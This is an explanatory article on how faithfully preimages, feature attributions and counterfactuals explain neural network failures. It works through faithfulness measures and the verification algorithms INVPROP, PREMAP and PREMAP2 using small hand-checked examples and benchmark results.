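# Faithful explanations of neural network failures: preimages, feature attributions and counterfactuals

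## What would make an explanation of a network's failure faithful?

A neural network is a function with many numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit a set of examples. Networks steer vehicles, read medical scans and score loan applications, and their operators sometimes regard the outputs as wrong or dangerous. Someone then has to explain such an output, but people can seldom do so by reading the network's numbers. Researchers in formal verification approach this problem by treating the network as a mathematical object and proving things about it, while researchers in explainable AI (XAI) summarise its behaviour for people to read. Between them, the two fields offer three common ways to explain a bad output: compute the region of inputs that lead to such outputs, score each feature of the input by how much it contributed, or find a similar input for which the bad output goes away.

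These explanations can disagree about the same failure, and a convincing one may be untrue of the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which the claims in an explanation are true of the network. Judging it depends heavily on working out what those claims are.

### The failure as a set of inputs

Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, at least in principle. Such a network passes a list of numbers $x$, called features, through a series of layers. The features might be pixel values, sensor readings or the entries on a form. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants. Between layers, a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The final output $f(x)$ is one or more scores, and a classifier picks the label with the highest score.

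To speak exactly about failure, someone has to write down which outputs count as failures. Call that set $O$, and call any output in it a flagged output. Someone also has to fix the inputs under study, a domain $C$, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph. Together $O$ and $C$ make up the specification. The preimage is then the set of all inputs in the domain that the network maps to a flagged output:

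$$f_C^{-1}(O) = \{x \in C : f(x) \in O\}$$

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that controls an object moving in a room with an obstacle. If $O$ holds the states inside the obstacle, the preimage holds the states to avoid now, because from them the object will collide one time step later. $O$ can also represent a classifier's decision. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its method with a small network that assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots. The preimage of "lot 1" is the part of the square where lot 1 scores at least as high as each of the other three.

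An even smaller case can be worked by hand. Suppose a network with a single hidden unit computes $f(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ for two sensor readings between 0 and 1, and flags any output of 0.5 or more. The preimage of the flagged outputs is the corner triangle where $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5$, which covers one eighth of the square of possible readings.

Nobody can do this exactly for large networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into pieces and is linear on each one, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that the exact computation is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore settle for regions that err in a known direction. An under-approximation is certain to contain only flagged inputs,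 but it may miss some. An over-approximation is certain to contain every flagged input, but it may also include harmless ones. In the two-sensor example, the small square where both readings are at least 0.75 is an under-approximation, and the larger square where both are at least 0.5 is an over-approximation with twice the triangle's area.

Coverage is the share of the preimage's volume that an under-approximation includes. The small square fills half the triangle, so its coverage is 50%. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the practical task as building a set of non-overlapping polytopes (bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities) that lie inside the preimage and cover at least a chosen fraction of its estimated volume.

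### Verifiers

The certainty in those definitions has to come from a verifier, a program that takes a region chosen in advance and proves that a stated property holds for every input in it, finds an input that violates the property, or gives up. Preimage methods have to find the region themselves, but they borrow most of their techniques from verifiers.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, gives the standard vocabulary. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict and its reports of a violation are also correct. Soundness matters more to someone who wants to rely on a proof, because a sound verifier that often reaches no verdict is merely unhelpful. The scoring at the field's annual competition follows the same priority. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th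 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, no verdict earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two verifiers disagreed, the organisers put the burden of proof on the verifier that reported a violation and ran the network on the input it had supplied to check whether the property failed.

Many verification algorithms prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round them. The proof is therefore sound for the network as modelled, and an input very near the boundary of the flagged set can fall on the other side when the network runs on actual hardware.

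### Explanations that start from one input

Most people who explain networks use neither regions nor verifiers. They start from a single input and its output. A feature attribution is a score for each input feature, meant to say how much it contributed to that output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, take a network that predicts the outcome for patients in critical care: an attribution would give each patient a number for age, another for each pre-existing condition, and so on. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original for which the output changes in a stated way. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the counterfactual might be the same application with a higher salary, which the model approves. (It is easy to confuse this with a verifier's counterexample, which is an input that breaks a property someone hoped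 to prove.)

Attribution is by far the more common tool. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. About 71% had used feature attribution, and together they named sixteen techniques for it.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones, a distinction that most later discussion uses. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can be either without being the other. A language model trained on human-written justifications will produce similar ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect the computation behind the answer. Jacovi and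 Goldberg worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. That may be worse than having no explanation, since the judge takes the stated reasons for the real ones.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and their accuracy goes up, even though none of the highlights accurately describes what the model used.

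The difference matters most when explaining an error. People judge an explanation by what they would have looked at themselves, which is at least a reasonable guess about the network when its output is correct, but when the output is wrong it is a guess about what the network should have done. Haufe and colleagues mention an image classifier that had come to rely on a watermark in the pictures. An annotator would mark the object as evidence and ignore the watermark, so a test based on agreement with the annotator would penalise an explanation that correctly identified the watermark. Jacovi and Goldberg accordingly exclude human judgement and human-supplied labels from any test of faithfulness.

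There is some evidence of this gap in practice. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected texts in which people had marked the passages that supported the right answer, and compared several ways of scoring words. On movie reviews, scores taken from a network's attention weights (internal weights that determine how much each word feeds into later steps) agreed with the human markings better than scores from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Agreement was 0.417 for attention and 0.280 for LIME, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the network's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention. By this measure, LIME was better at identifying the words that affected the network's prediction, even though it agreed less with people.

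### Three measures of faithfulness

If human judgement can't be used to test whether an explanation is faithful, the explanation has to be tested against the network itself. The usual approach is to change the input, run the network again and compare the result with what the explanation implies. We write $s(x)$ for the network's score in favour of the output in question.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution $\phi$ as a prediction. If each feature has a score, then multiplying the scores by a change $I$ in the features and adding up gives a predicted change in the output. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction, over whatever distribution of changes the evaluator has chosen:

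$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \phi - (s(x) - s(x - I))\right)^2\right]$$

Lower infidelity is better, but which attribution scores lower can depend on which changes to the input are tested, as the two-sensor network shows. At the input $(0.9, 0.9)$ its output is 0.8, which is flagged. One possible attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output moves with each reading, which is 1 for both. Another splits the 0.8 evenly, giving 0.4 to each reading, or about 0.44 per unit. Setting one reading to zero lowers the output by the full 0.8. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.9 and the even split a fall of 0.4, so their infidelities are 0.01 and 0.16, and the gradient scores better. Setting both readings to zero also lowers the output by 0.8, but the gradient predicts a fall of 1.8 and the even split predicts exactly 0.8. Their infidelities are now 1 and 0, so the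 even split scores better.

Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. The gradient has the lowest possible infidelity in the limit of tiny changes to one feature at a time. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, are optimal once multiplied by the input, for a particular distribution over groups of features that the evaluator removes together. Several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of $I$, and the formula provides no basis for preferring one choice over another.

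DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for a simpler kind of explanation, a rationale $R$, which names a set of features as the important ones without scoring them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the named features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the named features are kept:

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R)$$

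Here $x_{\setminus R}$ is the input without the features in $R$, and $x_R$ is the input with only those features. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the measure's name, low sufficiency. One can test an attribution the same way by taking its few highest-scoring features as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues offered both measures as a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question.

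This question is still open, partly because measures of faithfulness can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, November 2026) proves that any two of these three measures rank some explanations of the same output in opposite orders. The proof is a single small example. A model has four features, each present or absent, and its score is 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The example compares three attributions of the score, and the rationale for each is its top two features.

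| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The attribution in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its two leading features leaves a score of 1 out of 20. This happens because the features work in combination, as features in neural networks generally do. It isn't due to an oddity in the model, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

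### What an evaluation has to specify

One could take this as a sign that two of the three measures are mistaken, or that all of them are noisy estimates of some true faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues argue against both readings. The measures share a standard of accuracy, which is how the model's score responds to changes in the input, and each formula computes its own quantity exactly. What differs is the claim they test. On their account an evaluation of faithfulness has to fix three things:

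- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs to run through the model;
- the assessment, meaning what response at each of those inputs counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, meaning how to combine the assessments into one number.

Infidelity averages the squared error over comparisons drawn from a chosen distribution. Sufficiency makes one comparison, between the full input and the rationale alone, and measures how much of the score remains. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form, and each ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

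Requiring an explanation to be accurate does not settle these choices, because the same explanation can be read as different claims. A list of important words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A list of scores can be used to predict what happens when each feature changes, to rank the features by importance, or just to pick out the top few.

In lending, this choice can affect what a rejected applicant is told. A US creditor that turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects evenly assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the delinquency and the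 inquiries. But correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also miss important factors. If either of two adverse factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither is counted as contributing. Which claim the notice should make depends on its purpose, and Shanklin and colleagues think that the purposes conflict in this case.

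A fair objection to all of these measures is that they use only inputs and scores, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg wanted explanations to reflect the model's reasoning process. Two networks that compute the same function through different internal processes would get the same results. Finding out which process a network uses requires another kind of evidence. For a flagged output, though, much of what people need to know is about behaviour, such as when it happens and what makes it stop, and claims about behaviour have the advantage of being checkable.

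### Three questions for any explanation

Shanklin and colleagues analyze only attributions and rationales, but the lesson also applies to regions and counterfactuals. One can ask what any explanation claims, which inputs the claim covers, and how someone could check it.

An under-approximation comes with the claim that every input inside the region gives a flagged output, and this claim doesn't cover inputs outside the region. A single harmless input inside would refute it, but no number of flagged samples would establish it, so it has to be proved. For an over-approximation, the claim is that every input in the domain but outside the region is harmless, and one flagged input there would refute it. Both claims specify which inputs they cover, which partly meets Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal that researchers stop looking for universally faithful methods and state for which inputs an explanation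 holds. Either claim can be true but uninformative, since the empty region is a sound under-approximation of anything and the whole domain is a sound over-approximation. Coverage and tightness therefore matter as well as truth. Even a tight region doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does there.

A counterfactual is the smallest claim, that the network's output for one named input is not flagged. Anyone with access to the network can check this by running it once on that input. Neighbouring inputs may still give flagged outputs. Calling the input the nearest one that avoids the flag is a much larger claim, because it means that every closer input gives a flagged output. A counterfactual also describes only the network's output. Haufe and colleagues point out that a change that alters a model's prediction need not alter the thing predicted, just as treating a symptom need not cure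 the disease.

The first problem with feature attributions is that it is often unclear what they are meant to show. Haufe and colleagues complain that people who propose attribution methods rarely say what one may conclude from the scores, or under what assumptions, and that often the only definition of the "importance" a method computes is the algorithm itself. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, so at least 45% claimed to test faithfulness without such a definition. These percentages are rough, because the language model's agreement with human readers, 88%, was measured on only 25 answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, 44% of whom said they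 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

Deciding which inputs an explanation should cover is hard for attributions too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts, within a stated tolerance, the effects of changes to the input or the model's internal state. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for those changes. A model that was never trained on inputs with a word blanked out will still return a score for one, but the score may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs more than the role the word played.

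All of this applies even to the two-sensor network, where nothing is hidden. Suppose an engineer reads that $x_1$ contributed 0.4 to the flagged output of 0.8. This is correct as a statement about how to divide up the total. But it doesn't mean that the output would have been 0.4 without $x_1$, or that $x_1$ would have produced 0.4 by itself. In both cases the output would have been zero, because the unit stays at zero until the two readings add up to more than 1.

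## How can one compute the inputs that lead to a flagged output?

Running a network forwards takes a single pass through its layers, but no equally simple method works backwards, because a ReLU maps both −1 and −100 to zero and discards the difference between them. The inputs that lead to a flagged output therefore form a set, often in several separate pieces. Preimage algorithms differ mainly in how they describe that set and in whether they err by missing part of it or by including inputs outside it.

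Most algorithms for computing preimages require linear inequalities to define the flagged outputs. For example, "label 1 scores at least as high as label 2" is the inequality $y_1 - y_2 \ge 0$. An algorithm can add each inequality to the network as an extra linear layer that outputs a margin $g(x)$. An input satisfies the inequality exactly when $g(x) \ge 0$, and it belongs to the preimage when all its margins are at least zero.

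An example small enough to check by hand makes the algorithms easier to follow. The network takes two inputs between −1 and 1 and computes $f(x) = \max(0, x_2) - \max(0, x_1)$. The specification flags any output of 0.5 or more, so the margin is $g(x) = f(x) - 0.5$.

### Exact inversion

For a given input, each ReLU is either on (passing its own input through) or off (outputting zero), and the activation pattern is the list of units that are on. Within a bounded domain, the inputs that share a pattern form a polytope on which the network is linear. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses this fact to explain a control policy, since inside each polytope the chosen action is the one with the highest of several linear scores.

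Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, describe an algorithm that works back from the output one layer at a time. It alternates between two steps:

- To undo a linear layer, substitute. If the set to invert is $\{y : Ay \le a\}$ and the layer computes $Wx + b$, the preimage is $\{x : AWx \le a - Ab\}$, which has the same number of inequalities.
- To undo a layer of ReLUs, go through the on/off combinations one at a time. Where a unit is on, leave it as it is in the inequalities. Where it is off, put zero in its place and let its own input be any number up to zero. The preimage is the union of the resulting pieces.

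The small network has four combinations of on and off units. With both units on, the margin is $x_2 - x_1 - 0.5$, so the preimage includes the inputs in that quarter of the square where $x_2 \ge x_1 + 0.5$. With only the $x_2$ unit on, the condition is $x_2 \ge 0.5$. The other two combinations add nothing, because the output can't rise above zero while the $x_2$ unit is off. The preimage is therefore two polytopes with a total area of 0.625, in a square of area 4.

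Exact inversion can find bad behaviour far from the training data. Forets and Schilling trained a small network to reproduce the parabola $x^2/20$ from samples between −20 and 20, then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. For the true parabola, those inputs run from 44.72 to 45.83 and from −45.83 to −44.72. For the network, they ran from 68.46 to 71.48 and from −80.88 to −77.35, so it had extrapolated badly and asymmetrically. Someone testing inputs one at a time would have had little idea which ones to try. The same algorithm also proved that the network never outputs a negative number, because the preimage of the negative numbers was empty.

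The exponential number of pieces makes these inputs hard to compute. A layer of $n$ ReLUs has $2^n$ on/off combinations, and a network with $k$ such layers has up to $2^{kn}$. Forets and Schilling noticed that most of the resulting sets are empty, but an algorithm still has to check each one. Although $2^{kn}$ is only an upper bound, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) cites a proof that, when the layers are wider than the input, the actual maximum number of linear pieces also grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers.

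Zhang and colleagues measured how long it takes to compute preimages exactly, using a method that Matoba and Fleuret published in 2020. On the parking-lot classifier, which has two inputs and 20 hidden units, the preimage of each lot consisted of between 7 and 20 polytopes. Finding them took 53 minutes on average. The method could not process controllers with two layers of 64 units.

### Linear relaxation, and branch and bound

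Approximate methods avoid the enumeration by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose that $z$, the input to a unit, always lies between $l$ and $u$. If $u \le 0$ the unit is always off, and if $l \ge 0$ it is always on, so in both cases it is already linear. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and it obeys

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

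The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, so an algorithm can use the slope that gives the best final result. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the relaxation error as the area between these lines and the true function, which shrinks as the range of $z$ narrows.

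The same idea works for any activation function that can be bounded above and below by lines. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for a widely used verifier, bounds the sine function with a chord on one side of the curve and a tangent on the other.

To bound a whole network, an algorithm starts from the margin and substitutes backwards. The margin is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. For a lower bound, the algorithm replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its lower line and each unit that has a negative weight with its upper line. What remains is a weighted sum of those units' inputs, which are in turn weighted sums of the units one layer earlier. Carrying on to the first layer gives two linear functions of the input that hold everywhere in the region:

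$$\underline{a}^\top x + \underline{b} \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; \overline{a}^\top x + \overline{b}$$

In the small network both units are unstable over the square, with $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. The upper line for each is $(z+1)/2$, and the bounds on the margin come to

$$\alpha x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - 1 \;\le\; g(x) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \alpha x_1,$$

where each side can use its own $\alpha$.

When such bounds are too loose to settle a question, a verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the region in two and bounds each part separately. It can halve the range of an input feature, which narrows the range of every unit that depends on that feature. It can also split the region where one ReLU switches on, which makes that unit linear on both sides and removes its relaxation error.

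### INVPROP: enclosing the flagged inputs

Kotha and colleagues compute over-approximations with an algorithm named INVPROP, for inverse propagation. They choose a direction $c$ in the input space and look for the smallest value of $c^\top x$ among the flagged inputs:

$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in C, \;\; f(x) \in O$$

If the minimum is $m$, every flagged input lies in the half-space $c^\top x \ge m$. Repeating this for many directions and intersecting the half-spaces encloses the preimage in a polytope. Any number below the true minimum also gives a valid half-space, only a looser one, so nobody has to solve the problem exactly. Kotha and colleagues simplify it in stages:

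1. They write the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which a variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether each ReLU is on. This is exact, but solving it is NP-complete.
2. They relax it to a linear program by letting each unstable ReLU take any value in the triangle between its bounding lines. Solvers can handle this, but too slowly to run it again for every unit in the network.
3. They pass to the Lagrangian dual, which moves the output constraint into the quantity to minimise and attaches a multiplier $\gamma$ to it.

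With a single margin, the last stage looks like this, where linear bounds stand in for $g$ in the actual computation:

$$\max_{\gamma \ge 0} \; \min_{x \in C} \; \left[\, c^\top x - \gamma\, g(x) \,\right]$$

This is still a lower bound for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Flagged inputs have margins of at least zero, so subtracting $\gamma\, g(x)$ cannot increase the value at those inputs. Taking the inner minimum over the whole domain instead of only the flagged inputs cannot increase the result either. With $\gamma = 0$, the output constraint drops out and the calculation reduces to ordinary bound propagation over the whole domain. A larger $\gamma$ raises the value at harmless inputs, whose margins are negative, so that they stop setting the minimum. INVPROP improves $\gamma$ and the slopes $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, using passes through the network that run quickly on a graphics processor.

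In the small network, suppose we want a lower bound on $x_2$ among the flagged inputs. Using the upper bound on the margin with $\alpha = 0$, we minimise $x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma x_2$ over the square. With $\gamma = 0$ the minimum is −1, which tells us nothing new because every input in the square has $x_2 \ge -1$. With $\gamma = 2$ the expression is zero everywhere, so every flagged input has $x_2 \ge 0$. This bound is correct but loose, since the true minimum is 0.5.

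The loose answer is still useful, because if $x_2 \ge 0$ for every flagged input, the $x_2$ unit is always on for those inputs and needs no relaxation. The upper bound on the margin then tightens to $x_2 - \alpha x_1 - 0.5$. A second round with $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ gives $x_2 \ge 0.5$, which is exact.

INVPROP has to tighten its bounds repeatedly because the output constraint also restricts the units in earlier layers, and a narrower range in any layer can lead to narrower ranges in all the others. In ordinary verification, the range of a unit depends only on the layers before it, so one sweep from input to output is enough. INVPROP sweeps from the last layer back to the first and repeats the sweep for as long as the bounds improve. The extra computation is worthwhile because INVPROP can reuse the tightened ranges for every direction $c$.

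Their main test is the moving object and its obstacle, where the state is the object's position and velocity. At each time step the policy network outputs a control value. The velocity changes by this value, and the position changes by the current velocity plus half the control value. The obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 at velocities between −0.25 and 0.25. The policy and the physics together form a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 units, and chaining copies of it gives the state several steps later. Kotha and colleagues computed the preimage of the obstacle up to ten steps back, using 40 half-spaces for each enclosing region.

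ReBreach-LP, the best earlier method, returned a region about 4,021 times the volume of the preimage. INVPROP's region was 1.46 times the volume and took 18 seconds to compute, compared with 43 for ReBreach-LP. The claim that INVPROP's bounds are more than 2,500 times tighter is based on this comparison. The factor is so large largely because the older method's errors compounded badly over ten steps, but a ratio of 1.46 is good in its own right. Repeated tightening was essential to that result and shrank the enclosing volume by four orders of magnitude at ten steps. On a quadrotor model with six state variables, INVPROP again gave a much smaller region in about a third of the time. Kotha and colleagues report a 257-fold improvement, although the volumes they list, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570.

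An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so it fits badly around a preimage that has dents or separate parts. Kotha and colleagues found this problem with a classifier trained to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, where the familiar inputs formed two clusters in the plane. INVPROP took 4 seconds to enclose the region classified as familiar, but the enclosure had 4.39 times the region's volume. Solving the mixed-integer program lowered this ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes. Dividing the plane into quarters and enclosing the preimage in each one separately lowered it to 1.14 and took 12 seconds.

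The paper also reports a robustness verification result, rather than a computed preimage, for an object detection network with 167,000 units. For each test image, the goal was to determine whether any small change to the image could break the detection. INVPROP uses the broken detection as the output constraint and tightens the ranges of the units accordingly. If the constraints contradict each other, the preimage is empty and the network is robust at that image.

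The verifier α,β-CROWN proved 348 of the benchmark's 464 instances without tightening the intermediate ranges. Of the other 116, it proved 48 by itself and 6 more when Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to the last two intermediate layers. Each run ended in a proof or a timeout, and none produced a description of the inputs that make the detector fail. Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best for simple boxes when there are many input dimensions. The computation needed to tighten every layer also grows with the square of the network's depth, so they applied INVPROP to only two layers here.

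### PREMAP: filling the preimage from inside

INVPROP's over-approximations don't identify any input that is certain to fail. Zhang and colleagues designed PREMAP to produce under-approximations as well. It uses the linear bounds on the margin directly, through two implications that hold for every $x$ in the region:

$$\underline{a}^\top x + \underline{b} \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \ge 0 \qquad\qquad g(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \overline{a}^\top x + \overline{b} \ge 0$$

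If the lower bound on an input's margin is at least zero, the true margin is too, so the inputs that meet this condition form an under-approximation of the flagged inputs. They form a polytope because the bound is linear. Every flagged input has a margin of at least zero, and therefore an upper bound of at least zero, so the inputs whose upper bound is at least zero form an over-approximation. When several inequalities define the flagged outputs, PREMAP bounds each margin separately and intersects the results.

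For the small network, the lower bound with $\alpha = 1$ gives the triangle where $x_2 \ge 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1$. Its area is 0.25, so its coverage is 40%. With a slope of $\alpha = 0$, the region would be empty. Cutting the square along $x_1 = 0$ leaves the $x_1$ unit off in the left half and on in the right half, so it no longer needs a relaxation in either. The lower bounds, again with $\alpha = 1$, become $x_2 - 0.5$ on the left and $x_2 - x_1 - 0.5$ on the right. These bounds give the same two polytopes as exact inversion, so one cut raises coverage to 100%.

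Larger networks need many cuts, and PREMAP's success depends on making them in the right places. It repeats the following loop until it reaches a target coverage or runs out of iterations:

1. Draw random points in each subregion to estimate the gap in volume between the preimage and the polytope found so far, and select the subregion with the largest gap.
2. Cut that subregion in two, either by halving the range of one input feature or along the boundary where one ReLU switches on.
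3. Compute a new polytope in each part, adjusting the slopes to make it as large as possible for an under-approximation, or as small as possible for an over-approximation.

The random points only guide the search. Each polytope still follows from the implications above, so a user can stop the loop at any time and keep a valid region. A verifier using ordinary branch and bound chooses its cuts and slopes based on the single worst input, whereas PREMAP chooses them to gain volume.

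Volume is hard to optimise when it is estimated by counting the sample points inside the polytope, because a small change of slope often leaves the count unchanged, and early in a run the polytope may contain no points. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the count with a smooth score that also rises as points get closer to being inside. Using this score to choose which feature to halve cut the computing time for under-approximations of several controllers by 51% on average.

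On the parking-lot classifier, where the exact method took 53 minutes, PREMAP took about one second to build an under-approximation from three or four polytopes, with an average coverage of 94.5%. It also handled the controllers that were too large for the exact method. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, it reached 77% coverage with 25 polytopes in 13 seconds. The most demanding case was a controller with two layers of 256 units over the widest range of inputs, which needed 677 polytopes and almost ten minutes to reach 75%. An over-approximation of the same preimage, with 1.24 times the preimage's volume, needed only 43 polytopes and 42 seconds. Over-approximations typically need fewer polytopes and less time because the edges of each subregion help to enclose the preimage but don't help to fill it.

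Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP that can produce under-approximations. On a lunar-lander controller, both covered about 76% of the preimage, but PREMAP used 12 polytopes and took 8 seconds, while INVPROP used 256 and took 325 seconds. On the parking lots, INVPROP's over-approximations were slightly tighter than PREMAP's and took less time. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining INVPROP's tighter bounds in each region with PREMAP's better choice of regions.

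### From control problems to images

Halving input features works for controllers with few inputs but is impractical for images, because halving every feature once produces $2^d$ subregions for $d$ features. Cutting along ReLU boundaries works better. These boundaries are generally not linear in the input space, so PREMAP uses a linear bound on the boundary as the dividing plane. For under-approximations, it also adds a multiplier to each cut so that the condition "this unit is off" tightens the bounds through the rest of the network, much as $\gamma$ does for the output constraint in INVPROP.

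Zhang and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits. They let every pixel vary by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 and tried to cover the variants that the network still classified correctly. With the extra multipliers, 563 polytopes covered 75% of that set in six minutes, while 733 polytopes covered 17% without them. When they instead let each pixel in a central 4×4 patch take any value, coverage stopped at 43%.

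In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended the method to convolutional networks, the standard design for images. These networks apply the same small filter across the whole image, so they have many more ReLUs. The network the researchers tested had 28,800 in its first layer. Their version, PREMAP2, makes several changes to PREMAP, and they measured the effect of the main changes by switching them off in turn.

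The largest gain came from choosing better cuts. PREMAP picks the ReLU that divides the sample points most evenly, a criterion largely unrelated to how loose the bounds are. PREMAP2 picks the ReLU whose relaxation error appears to contribute most to the looseness of the final bound. Avoiding unnecessary work also helped a good deal. For instance, if a subregion contains no sample points from the preimage, PREMAP2 drops it from an under-approximation before starting the slow optimisation. Passing the consequences of each cut back to earlier layers had only a minor effect because this step itself takes time.

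The main test used 32×32-pixel photographs of traffic signs, each with a rectangular patch placed at random. Every pixel in the patch could take any colour, as though someone had put a sticker there. The goal was to cover at least 90% of the patches that leave the network's classification correct, in at most ten minutes. The table excludes cases where the first polytope met this target. It includes ProbSpec, a method by Boetius and colleagues that cuts only along input features.

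| Network | Method | Hard cases finished | Average coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | ProbSpec | 4% | 5% | 540 s |
| Fully connected | PREMAP | 32% | 37% | 420 s |
| Fully connected | PREMAP2 | 79% | 84% | 146 s |
| Convolutional | ProbSpec | 5% | 5% | 531 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP | 30% | 31% | 425 s |
| Convolutional | PREMAP2 | 68% | 69% | 221 s |

PREMAP2 finished more than twice as many of the hard cases as PREMAP on both kinds of network. (PREMAP could not run on convolutional networks until Björklund and colleagues adapted it for the comparison.) But average coverage on the convolutional network was barely higher than the share of cases finished, so the algorithm had usually covered very little in the cases that ran out of time. A user can stop the algorithm at any time and keep a valid region, but on a hard problem that region may be close to empty.

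These results are limited as explanations of a failure, partly because only the patch varies. A colour image of this size has 3,072 numbers, and a patch of between 3×3 and 6×6 pixels contains 27 to 108 of them. The rest of the photograph stays fixed, so each result covers only a small part of the space of images, and a different photograph or patch position needs a new computation.

The other limit is that the computed region consists of harmless patches. The rest of the domain contains every harmful patch, along with any harmless ones the algorithm failed to cover. To obtain patches that are certain to cause an error, one would have to compute a region that contains every harmless patch and take the patches outside it. Björklund and colleagues did compute such regions, with a target of at most 1.1 times the volume of the harmless set. But most patches are harmless, so the set of all possible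 patches often meets that target, and an algorithm can therefore reach it without identifying any harmful patch.

### Newer approaches

Much of the work since then still uses linear bounds but passes information back to the input in different ways. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) represents the input set as a linear image of a hypercube and carries the same hypercube through every layer. Because inputs and outputs share its coordinates, an inequality that defines the unsafe outputs becomes an inequality on the hypercube, which in turn constrains the inputs. Each round removes only inputs that are provably safe, so the remaining set still contains every unsafe input. If nothing remains, the network is safe. The method uses an enclosure of the preimage as a step towards verification, as INVPROP did in its 167,000-unit result.

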